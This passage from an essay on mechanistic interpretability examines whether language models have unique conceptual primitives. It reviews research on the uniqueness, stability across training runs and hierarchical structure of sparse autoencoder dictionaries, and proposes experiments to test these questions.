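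Yao and colleagues also find one study whose conclusion combines two claims. Arditi and colleagues took the average difference between activations on two kinds of prompt and used this vector to control whether a model refuses requests. They added the vector at its full length in one experiment, and in another they removed the activations' component along its direction, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both methods worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result, but they argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment supports.

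They consider the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact even if other weights would compute the same function. They agree, but say that this fact is about those weights and how they came about, so anyone who wants to generalise has to check other training runs. This seems right, and it leaves room for a modest claim about the primitives of a single trained model.

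### What a definite question would have to specify

If the question of whether a model has conceptual primitives is ill-posed, it has no answer until someone chooses a definition. Under a given definition, the model either has primitives or doesn't. It would therefore be a mistake to assign 40 per cent to "present but missed", 40 per cent to "absent" and 20 per cent to "ill-posed", because "ill-posed" describes the question rather than a third state the model could be in. The probabilities should be divided between "present" and "absent" separately for each definition. More failed searches can shift these probabilities, but can't show that a definition was missing.

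Defenders of primitives can fairly say that scientists often start with a vague term and make it more precise as they learn more, and that a vague term can still have clear cases. If a model lacked primitives under every reasonable definition, we could call them absent without choosing a definition, just as we can say that AND and OR cannot express NOT whatever standard of economy we use. But reasonable definitions seem to lead to different answers here, as they do for "labrador".

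Having to choose a definition does not make the dispute merely verbal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether philosophers who disagree about concepts could just use a different label for each theory's version. It points out that this would make almost any dispute look verbal, including one about what is morally good, and that the theories disagree about what explains thinking. Researchers who define primitives differently also make different predictions about a model, such as which interventions would change its answers.

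A question about primitives that has an answer would have to specify at least the following:

1. The model, the layer or layers, and the texts.
2. What kind of object a primitive is, such as a direction, a plane or a curve, and which claim about it is at issue.
3. What counts as building one concept from another, including the permitted operations. "Black" is a product of "mine" and the turn, but not a sum of them.
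4. What the stock has to account for, at what grain and with how much error.
5. Which stock to prefer if several suffice.
6. Whether people have to be able to understand the units.

One such question might be whether layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, run on English web text, has a set of at most 100,000 directions that meets three conditions. Sums of no more than 200 of the directions must reproduce 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, replacing the activations with those sums must raise the model's loss by no more than 1 per cent, and no direction in the set may be matched by a sum of five or fewer others to within 5 per cent of its squared length. These numbers are arbitrary, and someone with a different purpose would choose others. But if no such set exists, it is a fact about the model that this layer lacks primitives of this kind. If one does exist, it remains open whether other sets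 also qualify.

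## Whether there is one decomposition to find

Even under a precise definition of a primitive, several different sets of directions might qualify equally well. Mathematicians have worked out when a sparse decomposition is unique, and interpretability researchers have tested whether dictionaries trained separately on the same model agree. If many decompositions are equally good, the model has no unique set of primitives, just as propositional logic has no unique set of primitive connectives. Two dictionaries could then disagree without either search having failed.

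### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we already know the dictionary A and want to know whether an activation has only one sparse code. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states the classical condition in terms of the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one nonzero weight, is zero. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) add up to zero, and no two lie along the same line, so their spark is 3.

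If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with m or fewer active atoms each. If there were two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a list of weights with at most 2m nonzero entries, and the atoms multiplied by those weights would sum to zero. Then 2m or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

With the three atoms above, codes with one active atom are unique, because 3 is greater than 2, but codes with two active atoms aren't. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) is twice the first atom plus the second, and also the first atom minus the third. Most SAEs allow only non-negative values, which excludes the second of these codes, so for those SAEs the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

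The condition looks easy to meet in a large space. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and a dictionary of random directions almost always reaches this maximum. In 4,000 dimensions, codes with up to 2,000 active atoms would then be unique, and no SAE uses nearly that many at once.

But this guarantee applies only to exact reconstructions. Three atoms can be linearly independent even if one is very close to a weighted sum of the other two. Replacing that atom with the weighted sum then gives a different code with almost the same reconstruction. For approximate reconstructions, researchers use a stronger condition called the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for any combination of up to 2m atoms, the length of the weighted sum is close to the length of the list of weights. When this condition holds, activations that are nearly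 the same have nearly the same code.

Nobody can check either condition directly for a large dictionary, because there are too many combinations. An easier test uses coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. Codes are guaranteed to be unique if the coherence is below 1/(2m − 1). (Wang and colleagues give the limit as 1/(m − 1), which can't be right, since the three atoms above have a coherence of 0.5 but don't have unique codes for m = 2.) For 100,000 random atoms in 4,000 dimensions, the coherence is about 0.1, so the test guarantees uniqueness for at most five active atoms.

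The atoms of trained SAEs overlap more than they need to. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, found that the atoms became closer to perpendicular only when the loss penalised overlap. They trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with such a penalty and then adjusted the model to work with it, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics didn't fall. So a model can work with a nearly perpendicular dictionary, but this is weak evidence about the original model, since they had changed it.

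### When the dictionary is unique as well

In practice, researchers have to find the dictionary too, and a high spark is not enough to make it unique. The data must also contain the atoms in combinations and amounts that vary enough.

Suppose that exactly two atoms are active on each input and that their amounts vary freely. Inputs about dogs on beaches then fill part of one plane, and inputs about dogs in snow fill part of another. If the atoms for "dog", "beach" and "snow" are linearly independent, the two planes meet only in the line along "dog", so anyone who could identify the planes could also identify the "dog" atom.

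If dogs appeared only on beaches, there would be just one plane, and many pairs of directions would rebuild it equally well. If the two amounts were also always equal, a single merged atom would be enough. This happened with the coloured shapes, because every colour and shape was present in the same amount.

Varied data don't help if the atoms are linearly dependent. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on a circle with at most two active at a time, but so can the same three atoms turned by any angle. A thousand SAEs could reach the best possible loss on this data and each learn a different dictionary. If a model represents days of the week on a circle, the three atoms an SAE learns are therefore not a fact about the model, though the plane containing the circle may be.

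### A child that never appears without its parent

Concepts that form a hierarchy are a more limited problem for the argument from intersecting planes. "Dog" appears with and without "labrador", so the intersections still identify the direction for "dog". But every input that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", so the intersections can narrow the direction for "labrador" only to the plane that contains both directions.

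Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this freedom as an identity. If a parent has direction a and amount z, and its child has direction b and amount w, then for any number λ

z a + w b = (z + λw) a + w (b − λa).

The right-hand side shifts the child's direction along the parent's and compensates by changing the parent's amount. If λ is zero or positive, each latent is active on the same inputs as before. The table shows this for an input with one unit of each concept, where "dog" is (1, 0) and "labrador" is (0, 1).

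| Shift λ | Direction for "labrador" | Amount of "dog" | Cosine with the unshifted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 3 | 0.45 |

All four rows rebuild the activation (1, 1) exactly with two active latents. With λ = −1, the direction for "labrador" becomes (1, 1) and the amount of "dog" falls to zero, which is the absorption that an L1 penalty favours.

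So the data may determine which inputs contain "labrador" without determining the direction that represents it. Whether there is one decomposition can therefore depend on which of these we want it to specify. Most of the experiments below compare directions. By that measure, two runs that learned the first and last rows of the table would count as disagreeing about labradors, even though their latents respond to the same texts.

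### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent supplies something that was missing. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same content, which now appears twice in the reconstruction. Trying every latent in every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its similarity to every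 latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, which is twice the gap for the larger SAE.

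These missing latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, which is hardly evidence against a single decomposition. If a model has 100,000 primitives, a dictionary with 768 latents has to leave most of them out. The latents that did have counterparts are stronger evidence against one, because some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. For example, a latent for blue squares would resemble both a latent for "blue" and a latent for "square".

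To see whether such latents could be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

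The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often composites and that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

The meta-SAE is good evidence that these particular latents aren't atomic, though it explained only 55 per cent of the variance in their directions. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no atomic units. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had an average L0 between 35 and 44, even though the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest. Training for an L0 this low rewards an SAE for merging features into one latent, so the Einstein latent may be a composite that the training objective produced from parts GPT-2 represents separately.

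### Dictionaries from different starting points

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries depend on their random starting values. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

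Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. For sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A single dictionary can therefore lack an interpretable latent that another run would have produced. Clear and frequently active latents were more likely to be shared, although a fair number of unshared latents were also active very often.

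Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

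The unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of the unstable latents and 11 per cent of the stable ones.

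They also found that the unstable directions from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. They infer that the runs are learning different directions within a shared subspace, as happens with the three atoms on a circle, rather than just noise. This is plausible, but by their measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions occupy about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. Finding roughly the same region again is therefore much weaker evidence than recovering the plane of one circle would be.

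The amount of training data affects agreement as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, they found these shares of matching latents for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
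|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the latents did, so a good reconstruction score does not show that a dictionary has settled. These runs also probably began from the same random values, because in two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. If so, fully independent runs might agree even less.

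### Unfinished training and targets with no single answer

Runs may disagree even if there is something definite to find. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, two SAEs will learn the same directions if they have the same objective, their samples represent the same population, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique. When two dictionaries differ, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the difference doesn't show which.

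A search can fail even when there is a unique answer. The random directions that Korznikov and colleagues planted in 100 dimensions almost certainly had a spark of 101, more than enough to make codes with 20 active atoms unique. Yet when the directions occurred equally often, TopK recovered nearly all of them and BatchTopK almost none. With the circle, by contrast, even perfect training leaves more than one possible choice of atoms.

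Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the SAE's non-convex loss. Such a loss can have many valleys, and training may stop in whichever one is nearest to its starting point. Their explanation allows for some valleys being deeper than others, in which case better training would help, and for several being equally deep, in which case it would not.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make the decomposition unique and then find it. They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that an SAE is identifiable if the reconstruction error is low, the atoms occur in varied enough combinations and amounts, and the restricted isometry property holds approximately for the combinations that occur in the data. This last condition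 is much easier to check than the classical restricted isometry property because it ignores combinations that never occur.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different latents on the same inputs. Two researchers who agree on every atom in the dictionary could therefore still disagree about which concepts a text contains.

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative values, added a penalty for overlap between atoms that are active together, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. They tested each version on planted data with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, and on activations from Pythia-160M. In the table, similarity is the average cosine between matched directions in two runs, and overlap is the share of latents active in either run that are active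 in both.

| SAE | Planted: error | Planted: similarity | Pythia: error | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the planted data, the final version is almost perfectly reproducible. The planted amounts could be negative, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage, but much of the disagreement between earlier runs on this data still came from an encoder that couldn't find the right code.

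On Pythia, the same encoder gave the lowest error and the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, which may be right, but their results don't establish it. The planted data had exactly as many atoms as the SAE had latents, whereas Pythia may have many more than 4,096 features. The error on Pythia was also about 150 times that on the planted data. The theorem holds only when the error is low, so even with perfect optimisation it wouldn't guarantee much agreement on Pythia. The same results would also appear if many decompositions of Pythia's activations were about equally good.

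Other evidence suggests that unfinished training explains part of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed more the longer they trained, and the agreement Ghosh and colleagues measured was still rising at 50 million activations. But neither experiment shows where agreement would level off, and it would come close to 100 per cent only if there were a unique target.

Agreement between runs can mislead too, because they may share the same mistake. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on data with 100 planted atoms in 80 dimensions. Matched directions were more similar between two runs (0.57 on average) than between a run and the planted atoms (0.48). Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similarities between them may be partly due to that seed.

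Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by training an SAE whose latents have a fixed order, with the most useful first. This raised the similarity to the planted atoms to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the most important latents were more consistent between runs than in Matryoshka SAEs, but average consistency over all latents was lower. So far, SAEs designed for consistency have learned only part of the dictionary consistently.

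### A theory on which the atoms are unique

Peng and colleagues argue that the instability is compatible with a single underlying decomposition. They start from the equation f(x) = A z(x) as a postulate, with at most K atoms active on any input and a version of the restricted isometry property. They then ask what other dictionary could reproduce every activation exactly. According to their theorem, a competing dictionary must be identical to A, apart from the order of its atoms, if any one of the following is true:

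- It has the same number of atoms and the same limit K.
- It has a limit lower than K, whatever its size.
- It has fewer atoms and a limit below 2K.

So removing even one atom at least doubles the number of active atoms needed on some input. Peng and colleagues compare this to shrinking a vocabulary by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single word that means both together. Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the combined word and another that subtracts the sidewalk.

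Earlier uniqueness results applied only to dictionaries with the same size and limit, so this result extends them. Peng and colleagues also had the proofs checked in Lean, a computer proof checker, so any doubts should be about the assumptions.

The strongest assumption is richness, which requires every set of K atoms to occur together, in amounts so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. With 16,384 atoms and K = 32, there are about 10⁹⁹ such sets, and many make no sense, such as those that include "labrador" but not "dog". No language model can strictly satisfy the condition, because a finite vocabulary and a limited text length allow only finitely many inputs. The theorem could still be useful despite this, since many useful theories treat finite things as continuous, but the impossible combinations are a more serious departure from its assumptions.

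Exact sparsity is also a strong assumption. The theorem applies to a dictionary that leaves no error, while trained SAEs leave a good deal. To connect the theory with real SAEs, Peng and colleagues prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. If a dictionary has too few latents, m, but its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it approximately recovers each atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

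The guarantee is quite weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of the number of latents. Going from 4,096 latents to 131,072, a factor of 32, would raise the guaranteed number less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so it probably understates what they can do.

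The principle also compares a dictionary only with others that satisfy the restricted isometry condition, which excludes nearly parallel atoms. An ordinary SAE has no such restriction. This is one reason the theory doesn't contradict Dorrell's result that, under an L1 penalty and with no limit on size, the best dictionary has an atom for every direction in which activations lie.

For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a version of the principle that covers which inputs activate a latent, but not the latent's direction. A dictionary that is large enough and has enough active latents should contain one latent that is active whenever the parent is present and others that are active for each child.

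### Three tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that dictionaries overlap in specific ways, so Peng and colleagues could test it without knowing the true atoms. They used two large embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors for 90 million texts.

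The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave 60 and 66 per cent. More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

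A match here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Random directions in 3,000 or 4,000 dimensions would almost never be that close, so chance doesn't explain the matches. But the threshold is too loose to distinguish an atom from a composite. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a merged latent for dogs and labradors would count as a match for "dog". Two directions that both match a third can also be perpendicular to each other, so a latent's five counterparts need not match one another.

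Some latents that Peng and colleagues regard as mixtures would still count as persistent. In one dictionary with 2,048 latents, they describe a latent for words beginning with "ab" as 0.85 of an atom for "ab" plus 0.36 of an atom for "a". Its similarity to the "ab" latent in the largest dictionary should be about 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.7. They repeated the test with other thresholds and a stricter rule for pairing latents, but the figure of about 70 per cent depends on the 0.7 threshold.

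For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Usually about 1 per cent of these matched, and never more than 15 per cent.

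This result suggests that SAEs pick up something besides the peculiarities of one dataset. The baseline is rather easy to beat, though, because small changes in the data can rotate principal components with similar variance into one another. A comparison with two SAEs trained on the same dataset from different random seeds would have shown how much of the mismatch came from the data.

The third prediction concerns hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best identified each category. At every level, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some parent latents disappeared as dictionaries grew and then came back. The table shows the share of words with each prefix that activated the latent for "words beginning with a" in the Gemini dictionaries.

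| Latents | Active per text | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain this by treating some latents as molecules, or mixtures of atoms. A small dictionary has one latent for the whole family. A medium-sized dictionary has a latent for each pair of parent and child, so no single latent is active for the whole family. A large dictionary can have separate latents for the parent and each child.

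But the number of active latents also rose with size, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the parent no longer disappeared. They acknowledge that the splitting may come mainly from too low a limit on active latents. The parent's return is therefore good evidence that an SAE can miss a parent direction that exists, but weak evidence that adding latents brings it back. The first test doesn't have this problem, since they reproduced its result with 128 active latents at every size.

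All three tests also cover only embedding models. An embedding model's single vector for a text mostly has to represent what the text is about, whereas a language model's activations also have to track grammar, position and the next word. Many candidate primitives, such as "noun" or "because", may therefore matter less in an embedding. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream.

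### Which results really conflict

Peng and colleagues present their findings as running against the view that SAE features are unstable, but the numbers are closer than the conclusions.

| Comparison | What has to match | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose: two seeds, Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose: two seeds, Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
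| Gerasimov and colleagues: 96 seeds, GPT-2 | Decoder | About 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues: different texts, embedding models | Decoder | 26–59% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the models, sizes and criteria differ. Still, Paulo and Belrose regard 30 to 42 per cent as surprisingly low, while Peng and colleagues regard 26 to 59 per cent as support for common atoms. The two groups have different expectations. Two runs should match almost perfectly if a dictionary is a complete list of the model's features, but a match of a third to a half is unsurprising if it is a partial list that is less reliable for rarer features.

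The findings on dictionary size are also compatible, though they seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less with one another, while Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a small dictionary survive in larger ones. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or roughly 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072. All of these could recur in every run even if the runs disagreed about most of the other latents. Both groups, and Gerasimov and colleagues, generally found that frequent latents recur more than rare ones.

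The results on hierarchies have a similar explanation. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, but also in sparser ones, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents as their dictionaries grew.

The results of Peng and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Leask and colleagues, who found that the latents of a large dictionary were built from parts resembling the latents of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues found that latents in small dictionaries were mixtures of latents from their largest. One such latent mixes the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The two groups therefore disagree about whether the latents of large or small dictionaries are more basic. Both decompositions are mathematically possible, and Peng and colleagues assume that the latents of their largest dictionary can stand in for atoms.

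Their theory does imply a way to avoid this problem. If Leask and colleagues' large SAEs allowed too few active latents, as their L0 of about 42 suggests, those SAEs would have learned molecules, which a meta-SAE would naturally split into parts. A large dictionary with enough active latents should have directions that are closer to perpendicular and don't split in this way. Peng and colleagues report some support for this. Among 22 latents for words beginning with "a" and their prefixes, the median similarity between directions fell from 0.14 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the largest, which also had twice as many active latents.

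That is a small and unusually tidy set of concepts. If the latents of a large dictionary for a language model's residual stream still divided into interpretable parts when 200 or more latents were active, that would be strong evidence against the atomic theory for that model. If they didn't, Leask and colleagues' composites would look more like a product of the sparsity setting than a fact about GPT-2.

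## Experiments that could tell the three explanations apart

All three explanations are compatible with a missing latent, an unexplained remainder or a disagreement between runs. They differ more in what they predict for controlled tests, especially when researchers consider the results of several tests together.

| Test | Primitives absent | Methods inadequate | Target ill-posed |
|---|---|---|---|
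| 1. Add known directions to real activations | Search finds them but leaves much else unexplained | Search misses many of them | Search finds them, but its account of the rest changes with the settings |
| 2. Search models with known features | Search succeeds there and fails on language models | Search fails there too | Score depends on how researchers describe the features |
| 3. Vary seed, width, objective and data | Answers scatter on real data and converge on planted data | Answers scatter on both | Answers scatter on real data, but the rival dictionaries work equally well |
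| 4. Use a richer dictionary of equal description length | Error stays | Error shrinks if the units are planes or curves | Several kinds of dictionary do equally well |
| 5. Put the reconstruction back into the model | Behaviour suffers with every dictionary | Behaviour recovers with a better dictionary | Different dictionaries preserve behaviour equally well |
| 6. Fine-tune the model toward sparse sums with low overlap | Model has to change a lot | Model has to change little | Model adapts equally well to different dictionaries |

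These predictions are idealised, and a model could fit both the last column and one of the others. If several dictionaries work equally well, the model may have primitives under one definition and lack them under another.

### Adding known directions to real activations

The detection rates measured so far come from artificial activations. To measure the rate for a real layer, a researcher could add known directions to its activations, train a new dictionary on them and count how many of the added directions the dictionary recovers. The dictionary has to be new because an existing one would have been trained on activations without those directions.

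The additions need not disturb the activations much. Suppose about 60 native features are active on each token and contribute equally to the activation's squared length, about 1.7 per cent each. If the researcher adds 1,000 directions of that strength, each to one token in 1,000, a token gains one of them on average, and the squared length grows by less than 2 per cent.

The additions should match real features in frequency, size and correlation, and correlation is the hardest to match. In their artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a set of correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and switch a feature on when its number passes a threshold set by its frequency. This method would correlate the additions with one another, but not with anything the model already represents. To correlate them with what the model represents, the researcher could tie them to the text, for example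 by adding one direction throughout passages about dogs and a second only where the dog is a labrador.

Tying additions to text would also give each addition a correct description, so the experiment could check whether automatic descriptions of latents are right. Chanin's audit used artificial activations, so he had to leave out automatic interpretation, which requires real text.

If the search misses most of the added directions, inadequate methods are enough to explain why it misses native directions of the same kind. If it finds nearly all of them, its failure to find a concept needs some other explanation. The researcher should also count matches to random directions that nobody added, to see how often a match occurs by chance.

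Random directions could be too easy to find, because they would stand out in the dimensions where real activations hardly vary. A fairer test would use directions spread over the dimensions in the same way as real activations. A high recovery rate would still show only how well the search finds directions, though the researcher could also add circles and see what the search returns.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on real activations.

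### Models whose features are known

In board games, researchers can list concepts that a model should need. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers, one that had learned chess from 16 million human games and one that had learned Othello from 20 million random games. In the chess study, linear probes did much better than single latents.

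For chess, Karvonen and colleagues had 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They measured how well a dictionary covers these properties in three steps:

1. They treated each latent as a detector that is on when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.
2. For each property, they found the latent and the fraction with the highest F1 score.
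3. They averaged these scores over all the properties.

This measure penalises a dictionary that spreads a property over several latents, so the paper adds a second one. The second measure takes all the latents for which the property is present at least 95 per cent of the time when they are on, and predicts the property whenever any of them is on. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces can then help to reconstruct the board, even though it is off in most positions where a given piece from that arrangement is on its square.

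Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on what researchers expect to find. Their Othello properties are defined by black and white discs, for example, so a latent that perfectly tracks "mine" on some square would have an F1 score of only about 0.5 for "black".

Compiled models avoid this problem because researchers know their mechanism by construction. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score on four such models, whose programs reverse a list, sort it, sort it by frequency, or compute what fraction of the earlier tokens are of a certain kind.

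The score was the probability that the method ranks a part in the mechanism above one outside it. The parts were the query, key and value vectors of attention heads, and no input was longer than six tokens. The experiment is good evidence that SAEs can help locate a small computation, but it didn't test whether their latents match the program's variables.

A test of features would need compiled models that use superposition. *Tracr* produces these by compressing a compiled model with gradient descent. The compressed model drops unnecessary features and stores less important ones in superposition. The original program is then no longer a reliable guide to what a search should find, because the model may have dropped some of the program's variables. Researchers would first have to check which variables the compressed model still uses. Even a method that found all of them might not work on language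 models, which learn their own mechanisms.

Models trained with sparse weights learn their own mechanisms. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others and researchers can trace a computation more easily. Barez and colleagues include this approach among methods that aim to make models interpretable by design, and Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues, "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits".

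One group could trace the units of a sparse-weight model through its weights while another trained a dictionary on its activations without seeing the traces. The traces would be a less certain answer key than a program, since they would depend on the first group's interpretation. If the dictionary recovered the traced units, that would be weak evidence about ordinary models, because sparse weights may create the discrete units that researchers hope to find. Failure would be more informative, because a search that can't find units in a model designed to have them is unlikely to be reliable on an ordinary model.

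It takes fewer resources to keep an ordinary model and control its input sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses known concepts that are pairs of a word and a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject or "see" as the verb. It compares ordinary top-k SAEs with SAEs given an extra training signal to align their latents with these concepts. Both kinds reconstruct the activations well, but the ordinary SAEs' latents are worse at distinguishing sentences that contain a concept from those that don't.

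The activations are compatible with a dictionary that contains these concepts, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. This somewhat favours inadequate methods over absent primitives as the explanation. The support is limited because training with labels can produce a latent for anything linearly readable, whether or not the model uses it as a unit.

### Varying the choices that should not matter

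If a model has a single set of primitives, a good search should find that set with any random seed, any representative text and any sufficiently large dictionary. If the results differ, researchers can repeat the search on synthetic data built to have only one correct answer, where any differences must come from the search method.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran much of this test in *Beyond SAEs*. They replaced the SAE's fast encoder with a search that finds a code for each activation separately under an L1 penalty, then recalculates the active values without the penalty to undo shrinkage. They also penalised atoms that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

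The planted data had between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. The new method recovered nearly all the directions and their amounts in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and frequency distribution. When the features were equally frequent, the average similarity between a TopK SAE's latents and the planted directions fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest.

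Across methods and settings, the more closely seeds agreed, the better the method recovered the planted answer, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for amounts. So on data like these, disagreement between seeds is a sign that the method has failed.

Choi and colleagues then trained the same methods on activations from two vision models and two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Matched directions from two runs of their method had an average similarity of 0.84, and the values of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 per cent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, but only 2 and 13 per cent higher than the best SAE on each measure.

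If a method converges on planted data but scatters somewhat on real data, that is what we would expect if primitives are absent or the target is ill-posed. Choi and colleagues also suggest less drastic reasons, such as real data having more concepts with more uneven frequencies. Their planted features occurred independently, so the data contained no hierarchies of parent and child features. A method that does well without hierarchies may still do badly with them, so a fairer control would include them.

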